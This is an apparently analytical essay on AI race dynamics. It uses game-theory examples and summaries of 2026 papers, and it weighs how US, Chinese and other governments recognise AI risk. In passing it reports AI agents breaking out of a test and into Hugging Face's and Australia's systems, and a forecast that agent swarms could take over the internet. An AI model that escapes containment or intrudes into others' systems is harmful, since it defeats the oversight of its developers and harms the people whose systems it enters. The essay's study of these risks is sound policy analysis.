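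Suppose two states each use a modest AI system with a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one system causes a disaster is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. A more powerful version has a 20% chance, and neither state will accept more than 10%. Engineers then reduce the powerful version's risk to 8%, so both states switch to it, and the combined risk rises to 1 − 0.92², or about 15%.

If both states had already been using the powerful version, the same safety research would have cut the combined risk from 36% to 15%. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when it makes a system that was too dangerous to use just safe enough to use. Making the powerful version safer than the modest one would reduce the risk whether or not the states were already using it.

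In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds a milder effect in a simulation of three competing AI companies. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge and the companies kept developing at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by developing faster, so it falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tries, faster development cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain, so most of the gain remains. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions.

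### The decision in numbers

An example shows when fear of disaster is strong enough to stop a race. Two equally capable states each choose to race or show restraint. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a disaster −*C* to both sides. If a state races, its system causes a disaster with probability 0.15. If both race and their systems fail independently, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.85², or 0.2775. A state that races alone wins unless there is a disaster, and states that make the same choice have equal chances of winning.

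The table gives one state's expected payoff.

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| **Race** | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.361 − 0.2775*C* |

If the rival shows restraint, racing is the better choice as long as 0.85 − 0.15*C* is more than 0.5, or *C* is below 2.33. If the rival races, the threshold for *C* rises to 2.83.

When *C* is below 2.33, the states face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. For example, if *C* is 1, each state gets 0.5 if both hold back and only 0.08 if both race. If only one races, it gets 0.70 and its rival gets −0.15. Both governments therefore race, knowing that this creates a 28% chance of disaster. Holding back alone would give up any chance of winning and still leave a 15% risk from the rival's system.

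When *C* is between 2.33 and 2.83, the two states are in a trust game, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. If *C* is 2.5, a state does better by holding back only if it is at least 63% sure its rival will too. Two governments that both want to hold back may therefore race because neither is sure enough of the other. Above 2.83, a state does better by holding back even if its rival races, because the danger added by joining the race outweighs the chance of winning.

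Scharre's warning about perception applies to the trust game, in which a government will hold back if it believes its rival will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government will race even if it learns its rival is being careful, because a careful rival is easier to beat. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the contest over superintelligence is a trust game because racing risks war and loss of control.

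An enmity of *e* on Armstrong and colleagues' scale corresponds to a *C* of (1 − *e*)/*e* in this example, so *C* values of 2.33 and 2.83 are equivalent to enmities of 0.30 and 0.26. A state can therefore come to prefer restraint because it fears disaster more or because it minds losing less.

### Unequal rivals

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a similar game in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to examine whether a state might pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. One state is ahead and the other behind. Each can either race, with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pause and make its system completely safe. Racing improves a state's chances of winning but does not guarantee victory.

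They describe four "worlds", depending on what each state finds it best to do.

| World | What the states do | Equivalent in the example above |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | *C* below 2.33 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | *C* between 2.33 and 2.83 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | *C* above 2.83 |
| Subversion | The front-runner pauses and the laggard races | None, because the states are equal |

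Subversion resembles the gamble in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a disaster −2, and the front-runner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. Under the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot, their formulas give the laggard a 12% chance of winning if it pauses and 38% if it races. Racing raises the laggard's expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21, even after accounting for the risk of disaster.

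The front-runner still does better by pausing, which is worth 0.51 to it, against 0.45 for racing. It is so likely to win that rushing would add more danger than advantage. It therefore pauses, but a less careful rival may win and cause a disaster that harms both.

For two equal states under the same conditions, their formulas give a trust game when *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, a far wider range than 2.33 to 2.83. The range is wider mainly because only the winner's safety matters in their model, so a second racer does not add a second chance of disaster. A state whose rival is already racing therefore has less reason to stay out.

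The same thing happens in the simpler example if both systems contain the same fault, perhaps because one side copied the other's model. Two rushed systems would then fail together, so the chance of disaster would be 15% whether one state rushed or both did. A state would do better by joining a race its rival had started, no matter how terrible the disaster. Mutual restraint would still be stable for disasters with a severity above 2.33, but only if each state trusted the other.

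The better assumption depends on the technology. A single superintelligence might end the contest as soon as one side built it. Two armies that use fallible targeting software for years can each cause a disaster, so the risks add up. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing state might continue developing its own system, which would change their results.

Their paper is a preprint, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The paper shows that a pause can be in a state's interest under stated conditions, but it does not show whether governments fear disaster enough to meet those conditions.

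### Hidden progress and slow responses

States rarely make one final choice between racing and restraint. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their development speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. "Pacing" means developing only as fast as safety knowledge allows.

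Three rates determine whether pacing can last. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate *β*, and safety advances at a fraction *g* of top speed. If the risk is constant whenever development is ahead of safety, permanent pacing fails when that risk is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the risk is above (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent racing is unstable, because a leader would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival did not. Between the two limits, either racing or pacing can last, much as in a trust game.

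For example, if *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety advances at half of top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at three-quarters of top speed, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so a smaller danger is enough to support restraint.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress encourages restraint. As safety knowledge grows, companies can safely develop faster, so they give up less by being careful. But safety work can backfire through risk compensation if it makes the reckless option more attractive. A government that wants restraint should therefore prefer research that speeds up careful development.

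Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose safety advances at half of top speed, and a company's internal models become visible to its rival only after a year. If the company secretly moves to top speed, its rival will keep pacing for that year and fall behind by the equivalent of six months of full-speed development. The rival can then start racing, but it cannot undo that lead.

The greater the danger, the longer the delay in detecting cheating that pacing can survive. With *α* at 2, *β* at 1, safety at half of top speed and a discount rate of 3, pacing can survive a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time if the risk is 0.9, but only about 0.09 if the risk is 0.6. The companies must therefore detect cheating very quickly when the danger is moderate. If the risk is above the upper limit, pacing can survive any delay, because a company that raced ahead would hurt itself.

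Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by following internal development. This is practical for American companies that have agreed to admit reviewers, but a secret military laboratory is much less likely to let in a rival's inspectors. For states, the relevant delay may therefore be the time intelligence agencies need to discover a new system.

The players in this model are companies that care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but they do not model states. Compared with a company, a government that also cared about its citizens' lives would have a stronger reason to pace, but one that cared about military power might gain more from a secret lead.

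### How large is the incentive to race?

In Gan's simulation, the race runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing companies finish it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. When a common rule holds all three to the same level of research effort, chosen in their joint interest, the race takes 69 months and the risk falls to about 6%.

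Gan measures the incentive by how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard (the sum of each month's danger) before a company accepts the delay. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. A racing company requires 0.083, 33 times as much.

| Reason for demanding a larger reduction | Amount |
|---|---|
| The company wants its payoff sooner | 0.0025 |
| It counts only a third of the danger it adds for all three | 0.005 |
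| Arriving earlier improves its chance of taking the prize | 0.075 |

On these figures, the contest for the prize accounts for most of the incentive, but its share of the risk of catastrophe depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger its own research adds, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. Neither percentage alone measures the contest's effect, because the contest and the companies' failure to count all that danger reinforce each other.

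One company slowing down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of the three slows to the coordinated level, the other two also slow down, cutting the share of their computing power devoted to research from 50% to 35%. But the careful company is still exposed to the danger from its rivals. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which achieves about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would bring.

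The precise numbers deserve little weight because they depend on Gan's assumptions. Gan assumes how fast the companies race, then calculates how strong the contest must be to explain that speed. The 0.075 is the incentive such a race would require, and nobody has observed it in real companies. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan lowers it to 25%, a racing company demands about seven times the reduction that the common rule requires, instead of 33 times. If the risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest can produce the assumed speed.

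The direction of the simulation's result is more reliable than its size. A company or state has a reason to go faster than the group would jointly choose if it would keep most of the gains for itself but share the harm from a disaster with others. For states, the gains would include military power, which the simulation leaves out.

### What if the prize is smaller?

The case for racing depends on how much better winning is than losing. In the two-state example, a safe loss is worth nothing. If the loser instead kept half the value of winning, perhaps by buying or copying the winner's technology, the limits of 2.33 and 2.83 would fall to 0.67 and 0.92. States would then hold back to avoid much smaller disasters.

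*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews several good reasons to doubt that the first state to build a very capable AI would dominate the others. Slow procurement could delay that state's gains, and espionage could soon erase its lead. The political scientist James Fearon also argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence.

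But states act on the prize they expect. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disabling first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis, even if its rival could not carry one out. A race could also lead to war by speeding up the automation of military decisions and making the balance of power harder to judge. The simple example leaves out the risk of war, which would make a mutual race less attractive than it appears in the table.

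They also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that rushed because it assumed China was racing could provoke China into doing so. But this conclusion covers only superintelligence. China could show little interest in that and still compete hard over drones and targeting software, where a smaller advantage might decide a battle.

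### Who decides for a state?

Most of these models treat a state or company as one decision-maker that bears all the consequences of its choice, but real governments contain people with different interests. Roussel and colleagues point out that a ruling party also competes in elections, and may favour policies that help it in the short term but harm the country later.

Suppose the harm a disaster would do to a country, *C*, is 3 on the scale used above, which is enough to make restraint the better choice. If the officials in charge expect to leave office before it happens and count only half of that harm, they will behave as if *C* were 1.5. That puts them in a prisoner's dilemma, although the country as a whole is not in one. Similarly, the Osprey's managers faced the funding deadline, while the crew bore most of the danger.

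Divisions within a state can also restrain it, because cautious commanders, courts, legislators and suppliers may delay a system that political leaders want. The models do not show whether the pressure to deploy or the pressure to hold back is stronger, and the balance probably differs between countries.

In Gan's simulation, adding a third company to a two-company race raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. A country with several leading developers has a race inside its borders, even if its government would prefer to hold back. But the government can impose the same rule on all its own companies, a power it lacks over companies abroad.

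A third state could make restraint harder, because two governments that trust each other might still worry that it would use a pause to catch up. Roussel and colleagues justify using only two players on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated. That is reasonable for the most advanced models, but much less so for military drones, which many countries can build.

### A risk that nobody can measure

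The most important assumption is that states know how likely a disaster is. Roussel and colleagues' 15% is their own judgement of what surveys of AI researchers imply. Many respondents give much lower figures, and Gan cites medians of 5 to 10%. Asking more experts may not help much if none of them has a good way to estimate the risk.

Whatever its rival does, a state in the two-state example does better by racing if *C* is below 1/(2*p*) − 1 and by showing restraint if *C* is above 1/(2*p*) − 0.5, where *p* is the failure probability.

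| Chance that a rushed system causes disaster | Racing always pays if *C* is below | Restraint always pays if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 49.5 |
| 5% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 15% | 2.33 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 1.17 |

The trust game always covers a range of 0.5, which at low probabilities is much narrower than the regions on either side. A government's estimate of the risk will then usually matter more than its trust in its rival. But this conclusion depends on failures being independent. If a second racer adds little danger, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, trust matters over a much wider range.

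A low probability of catastrophe does not automatically justify racing. A government that believed a rushed system had a 1% chance of causing human extinction could hold back if it considered extinction more than 50 times as bad as losing the race instead of winning it. Officials may not think in such terms, and they may find it easier to imagine a rival's victory than a disaster that has never happened.

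Two governments can also disagree about the risk. Suppose both set *C* at 3, but one puts the chance of failure at 5% and the other at 30%. Whatever its rival does, the first expects to do better by racing and the second by holding back. Although they want the same things and fear the same disaster, the first deploys its system and exposes both to a risk that only the second considers too high.

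## Do governments recognise the danger?

Many governments may have no estimate of the chance of disaster, because knowledge inside a state is scattered among people who do not always talk to each other. Some Australian officials, for example, knew about the Medicare breach days before the people who could change national policy did.

Three signs help to show whether a state, and not just one of its officials, is aware of a risk: its leaders state the risk, an institution measures it, and the government changes a decision because of it. Any one of these can mislead. Leaders may say what an audience wants to hear, and ministers may not read an institution's measurements, however good they are. A changed decision is stronger evidence, but only if the government would have decided differently had it thought AI was safe. A ban on selling advanced chips to a rival does not meet that condition,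 because a government might want to hold its rival back even if it thought AI was safe. Halting a domestic developer is better evidence, because it sets back the country's own industry and a government has little reason to do that unless it believes the danger is real.

The tests must also be applied to a specific danger, because officials use "AI risk" to mean criminals and spies misusing a model, a system escaping its developer's control, or a rival getting ahead. A state may be well aware of one of these dangers and barely aware of another.

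### What Trump has said

Donald Trump's statements about AI risk changed several times in the autumn of 2026. At his golf resort in Ireland on 13 September, he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). That month he also told a Los Angeles audience by telephone that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax, according to the Financial Express's *'China has no guardrails'*. On 22 September he told the United Nations that "whoever wins SI" wins. In *Trump* (2026), the conservative site RedState quotes him as promising to encourage the technology and "not rein it in", while the Justice Department watched it closely.

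By 14 October Trump was telling a rally in Arizona that AI could become "too super" and that people had to keep an eye on it, according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*. On 6 November, three days after his party lost both chambers of Congress, he told CBS that he did not mind guardrails. Business Standard's *Trump says he threatened AI executive with arrest over security concerns* reports that he was "absolutely" open to working with Democrats on safety rules, provided they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He posted the same day that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. Less than two weeks later he again warned against robust regulations that would "stifle" the industry, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust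 regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

These statements can be reconciled. Trump consistently puts the contest with China first, and in November he accepted safety rules only if they left the American lead intact. He also told CBS that the risk was "not nearly as real as they talk" and could be managed. He therefore acknowledges a danger but thinks it is small. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that it was unclear what level of safeguards he had in mind.

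Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who also handles AI relations with China, went further in a prepared speech on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A prepared speech is better evidence of government policy than an informal remark, though Trump can overrule Bessent.

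### Leadership as a defence

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considers China getting ahead in AI a bigger risk than unsafe AI or job losses. "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," he told the Economic Club of New York in June, as Seth (2026) reports in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. The line is missing from the Treasury's prepared text, *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*, which lists AI among the "sources of national power" in which America must lead. But he made a similar claim on 8 September, saying that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", including America's large defence budget, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*.

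He has several reasons for thinking that its lead protects the United States. The leading country can set the standards, and in May he said that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world". He also doubted that China would discuss AI safety at all if it were ahead. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports both remarks and describes what may be a third benefit. As Anthropic's Mythos model and its competitors improved, the Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to patch weaknesses in their software. If a domestic company builds the first model that finds such weaknesses, its government has a chance to organise repairs before a hostile state has an equally good model.

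In the two-state game described earlier, a safe loss is worth 0 and a disaster −*C*. For an official who believes nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory, losing is about as bad as a disaster, so *C* is close to 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, as long as a rushed system has less than a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Such an official could believe almost every warning about unsafe AI and still want to go faster.

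A lead in AI protects a country from its rival's systems much better than from its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a leading American developer, and a larger lead over China would not have stopped them. A lead can also allow time for testing, but only if the leading country is willing to give up some of its lead. Bessent rules that out in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*, saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

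Seth's claim about why China agrees to talks is difficult to check, because China would probably agree to them whether or not the claim were true. He quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who said in May that the two countries needed to work together on governance because both were leading AI powers.

### What the United States measures and decides

American agencies are examining AI. Bessent told a House committee in September that federal agencies had been studying models for more than five months, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. The Treasury had also been consulting financial institutions since March, and it collects what it learns about resilience in a clearing house called Project Gold Eagle. A new Justice Department task force deals with criminal uses of advanced AI. Three security agencies investigated how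 Chinese developers copied American models and reported in September that the developers had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process.

Most of this work concerns hacking, crime and copying. CAISSI, which has a small budget and whose research is unpublished, is largely responsible for addressing the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. The Super Intelligence Force that Trump created in October could coordinate the agencies, but its stated purpose is to keep the United States in the lead. Its best-known member, the intelligence director Jay Clayton, told AI executives that preserving this lead was the most important national security priority, according to 24 часа's *Тръмп*, a Bulgarian report based on a German news agency's reporting.

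Danger appears to have changed a few decisions. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) mentions a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models. Trump told CBS that his administration had once warned the head of a large AI company to kiss his wife goodnight because he would be going to jail in the morning, and that the executive then "totally changed everything". If the story is accurate, the government was willing to restrain an American company during the AI race. But Trump named neither the executive nor the danger, so outsiders cannot check the story and other developers cannot learn from it.

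Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) says the White House Accord includes internal and external reviews, but the accord is weaker evidence because it is voluntary. November's new limits on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips are weaker evidence still, since an administration worried only about China would have wanted them anyway. Overall, the United States does reasonably well on all three tests for cyberattacks and criminal misuse, but its president doubts the risk of loss of control, and its testing body for that risk is small.

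### What Xi and his ministers say

Xi Jinping's public position has been steadier. At the opening of the 2026 World AI Conference, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". 张 (2026) quotes the speech in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a *People's Daily* article by the head of a provincial academy of social sciences. The article names loss of control as one possible cause of public harm and says the capacity to prevent harm should develop in step with the technology. This is close to what "keeping pace" means in the debate over safe deployment.

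China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, gave a more detailed account of the dangers in a magazine article on 13 September. Long extracts appear in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

| Chen's risk | What he has in mind |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes and AI-written posts to spread rumours and stir up conflict |
| Cyberattack | Models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber make hacking faster, cheaper and more automatic |
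| Espionage and leaks | Chinese users enter sensitive data into foreign AI products |
| Technological monopoly | Countries with a lead restrict exports in the name of national security |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automatic decisions make it hard to assign responsibility |
| Warfare | AI becomes a main actor on the battlefield, as in the war with Iran |

Chen writes, under the heading of social governance, that China's laws, ethical principles and oversight often lag behind AI in practice. This is a frank admission for a security minister, and it amounts to the weak claim that the capacity to deploy AI safely temporarily falls behind. But none of his six headings is about loss of control, and he starts with threats to the Communist Party's political security.

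Two of the risks Chen Yixin lists are also reasons to speed up AI development. He complains of technological monopoly and, like Bessent, counts the rival country's lead among the dangers of AI. He also writes that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will control the battlefield. A government that believes this will want better military AI, which fits China's plan to modernise its armed forces. 联合早报's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reports that his remedies include more research on chips and software, as well as a platform for supervising AI safety.

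### What China measures and decides

Chen's call to establish and improve a supervision platform shows that he sees a need for measurement, but not how much measuring already happens. The same is true of the *People's Daily* article, which recommends joint inspections, emergency drills and special monitoring of high-risk systems. China's internet regulator has at least categorised the dangers, naming five areas of AI safety risk on 1 September, according to 中新网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first issued in 2024, includes loss of control, but its guidance does not bind companies.

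China also requires companies to register certain algorithms with the state, so Trump was wrong to tell CBS that China "has no guardrails". But the rule was written to protect political security and may do little to contain an AI agent.

The Chinese government responded indirectly to the idea of slowing down. 吴 and 曹 (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, that a journalist asked Guo on 14 September about American executives' calls to slow frontier AI. 法治日报's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026) describes a question about American companies that call Chinese AI a threat. Guo condemned "threat narratives", confrontation and vicious competition, and called for open and inclusive AI. His answer fits the second question much better than the first. He declined to support a slowdown but did not argue that one would be harmful.

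Ten days later Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Within hours, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the two statements and reports that the American side had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 28 September, Guo said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to 中評社's *中方：願同美方開展人工智能等領域對話溝通*.

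Much of what China does in the name of AI governance would benefit it even if AI were harmless. Roytburg describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, as a way to share AI with the developing world. It also wins China friends and customers. An incident channel, by contrast, has little use unless serious incidents can happen. Both governments agreed to one, which is the best public evidence that each recognises some danger beyond the other's success. It is weak evidence of how large they think the danger is, because a channel requires little of them.

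### Britain, the EU and countries that buy AI

Other governments have less influence over the race, but some of them do better on the tests.

| | Leaders state the risk | An institution measures it | A decision has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Burnham has warned of it and will chair a Cabinet committee | AISI tests leading models before release | No frontier AI law so far |
| European Union | Lawmakers wrote it into binding rules | The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models | Enforcement began in August 2026, but other duties were postponed |
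| Australia | Albanese accepted 18 recommendations on AI incidents | A small institute advises, without legal powers | The government plans a law for 2027 |

Britain measures the danger best but has changed few binding decisions in response. Australia, which measures it less well, dropped its plans for mandatory guardrails in December 2025 but returned to binding rules because an AI agent had entered one of its own systems. That decision was relatively easy, since Australia has no leading developer to slow down.

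Countries that buy AI also worry that safety rules will cut them off from it. Pakistan's foreign minister told the UN Security Council that keeping human control over AI was the top priority. According to Roytburg, Pakistan also warned against letting safety measures become a way to deny other countries technology. A government in this position may recognise the same hazard as Britain and still oppose strict controls, because it expects others to decide who gets access.

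### The warnings of 2026

Governments had plenty of warning. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February by scientists led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do and how it can go wrong. Governments commissioned the series after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The report leaves the choice of policy to governments, which helped scientists from many countries work on it together. This also makes its effect hard to trace, because governments had no specific request to accept or refuse.

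Dario Amodei was much more specific in his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for developing the most advanced AI only as fast as safety work could follow. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* lists the essay's three proposals: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers on safety standards, and more international cooperation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the general idea, and "pace the frontier" became a slogan for it. Amodei also predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slowed down. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he wanted the United States to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

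Trump dismissed the warning the next day, and on 14 September he described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy". But his economic adviser Kevin Hassett said officials would meet that week to discuss next steps, and House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed that "some guardrails" were needed. Just over two weeks later, the White House Accord included outside reviews of AI companies, which resemble Amodei's first proposal. The essay may have contributed to this, but so may the July break-in and the approaching election.

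On 23 September, Amodei and Altman addressed the Security Council. Roytburg reports that Amodei suggested starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and finally set up a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Bengio told the Council that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control".

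The briefing probably did not cause the American proposal for incident notices, which became public the next day and resembled part of what the executives had requested. Bessent had met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, earlier that week, and the two governments were already preparing AI talks before Amodei's essay appeared. Of the requests made to the Council, a bilateral version of the alert system moved forward, but the verification system and the ban on AI-made biological weapons did not.

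### Why a warning may not register

Governments depend on AI companies for much of what they know about the dangers of AI. Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. American officials consult Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which Bessent has called "very good partners". If a company misses a problem, as OpenAI missed some signs of trouble before July, the government usually misses it too.

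Secrecy keeps even a good warning from spreading. Anthropic said it redacted METR's review to avoid helping other developers go faster, and governments have similar reasons to share what their spies learn with only a few people. So the officials who buy AI for hospitals or set a testing institute's budget may never see the evidence that would change their decisions.

Experts also disagree. Amodei thinks agents might soon be able to overrun the internet, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have years to adapt. A minister who is not a specialist can therefore find a respected expert to support almost any policy. The period Amodei gave for his prediction ends in September 2027. If nothing like it has happened by then, officials may take his next warning less seriously, even if better safeguards averted a real danger.

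Elections reward politicians for dealing with problems voters already notice. The Associated Press reports that AI became an issue in the American midterms largely because of data centres, which raise fears about electricity bills, water and farmland. Voters tend to give less weight to a catastrophe that has never happened than to a higher bill. But Trump spoke more favourably about guardrails after the election, which suggests that voters can also push a leader towards safety. Short political terms explain at most part of governments' reluctance to slow AI development, because Xi faces no election and has not endorsed a slowdown either.

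### A warning from an interested party

Officials in both countries suspect that warnings about AI serve the people who give them. Bessent told Congress that large laboratories must not gain "regulatory capture", meaning control over the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Vice President JD Vance called their requests for regulation a "Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

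Some evidence supports the suspicion. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models, which customers can use but not download, and Roytburg points out that the testing they propose would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to afford. Rules that small competitors and open-model developers cannot meet would protect the largest laboratories. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. When his team used closed American models to fight off the July attack, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team switched to an open model from China.

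Chinese officials have a different reason for distrust. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" because it combined an appeal for cooperation with controls on chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, thinks the obvious question for China is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts Chinese access to computing power. Trump, meanwhile, said China was the only one happy about the campaign against AI. Both sides had reason to dislike the essay, since slower American development could help China and tighter chip controls would hurt it.

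Officials have reason to discount a warning from someone with an interest in giving it, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new generation of models is seriously dangerous, and then a developer says that it is. The official should ask how likely the developer would be to say so if the models were dangerous, and how likely if they were not. The percentages below are illustrative.

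| Kind of warning | Chance of hearing it if the danger is real | Chance of hearing it if there is no danger | Official's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It also helps the company | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| It costs the company a good deal | 50% | 5% | 53% |

The self-serving warning raises the estimated risk only slightly, so officials who dismiss it are not being foolish. But Trump's belief that the feared events "won't happen" needs separate evidence, because a company's motives for warning about them are not evidence that they won't happen.

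Actions that cost a company money belong nearer the second row. OpenAI's pauses in training and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are more persuasive than a speech by its chief executive, though a pause might also help a company that wants to look responsible before regulators act. Evidence from victims and outside testers is more persuasive still, such as Hugging Face's notice of the July attack and Services Australia's confirmation of the flaw in its portal.

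That evidence shows, as the companies claim, that agents can leave a test and enter other people's computers. It leaves open whether a swarm could take over the internet within a year and whether chip controls would make anyone safer. A government can accept the finding about containment and still reject the policy a company attaches to it.

Claims that play down the danger warrant the same scepticism. Delangue's company depends on open models, which strict rules might limit. According to The Straits Times, Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China won appeared to be aimed partly at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. If officials distrust everyone with an interest, they need testers who work for the state and can examine the models directly. The US government distrusts American laboratories' advice on regulation, but it relies on them for most of the facts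 and spends little on its own testing centre.

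## What must rivals know before they hold back?

A government that is unsure whether to believe its own laboratories also has to judge a foreign rival that may be hiding its work, and what it believes about that rival can decide whether it races. In the two-state example from earlier, a rushed system has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, and *C* is the harm a disaster does, measured against the difference between winning and losing. Suppose *C* is 2.5. If the rival holds back, a state gains 0.025 by holding back too. If the rival races, holding back costs it 0.0425. Where *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is at least as good as racing when

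0.025*q* ≥ 0.0425(1 − *q*), or *q* ≥ 0.63.

This is where the 63% threshold mentioned earlier comes from. It changes quickly with *C*.

| Harm of a disaster (*C*) | Confidence in the rival's restraint that a state needs |
|---|---|
| 2.4 | 85% |
| 2.5 | 63% |
| 2.6 | 43% |
| 2.7 | 24% |
| 2.8 | 6% |

A state that becomes slightly more afraid of disaster can manage with much less trust, at least within this narrow range.

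Now suppose that one state sets *C* at 2.5 and its rival sets it at 2. If the first state holds back, the rival gets 0.55 by racing and 0.5 by holding back too. The rival also does better by racing if the first state races, so it races whatever it expects the first state to do. The first state can work this out, and it races too because it loses less by joining a race than by standing aside. Both would have preferred mutual restraint, but one state's awareness of the danger is not enough to prevent a race that carries a 28% chance of disaster.

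### Knowing that the other side knows

Two states can race even if both set *C* at 2.5. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other still sets it at 2, neither can be more than 50% sure that the other will hold back. That is below the 63% each needs to hold back itself, so both race.

Learning more about the rival's fears may not solve the problem. Suppose the first state becomes 90% sure that its rival sees the danger, but believes the rival is only 50% sure that the first state sees it. A rival with such doubts would race. The first state should expect that and race as well, even though it is nearly certain that the rival is equally worried. Each state also needs to know what its rival believes about that state's own fears.

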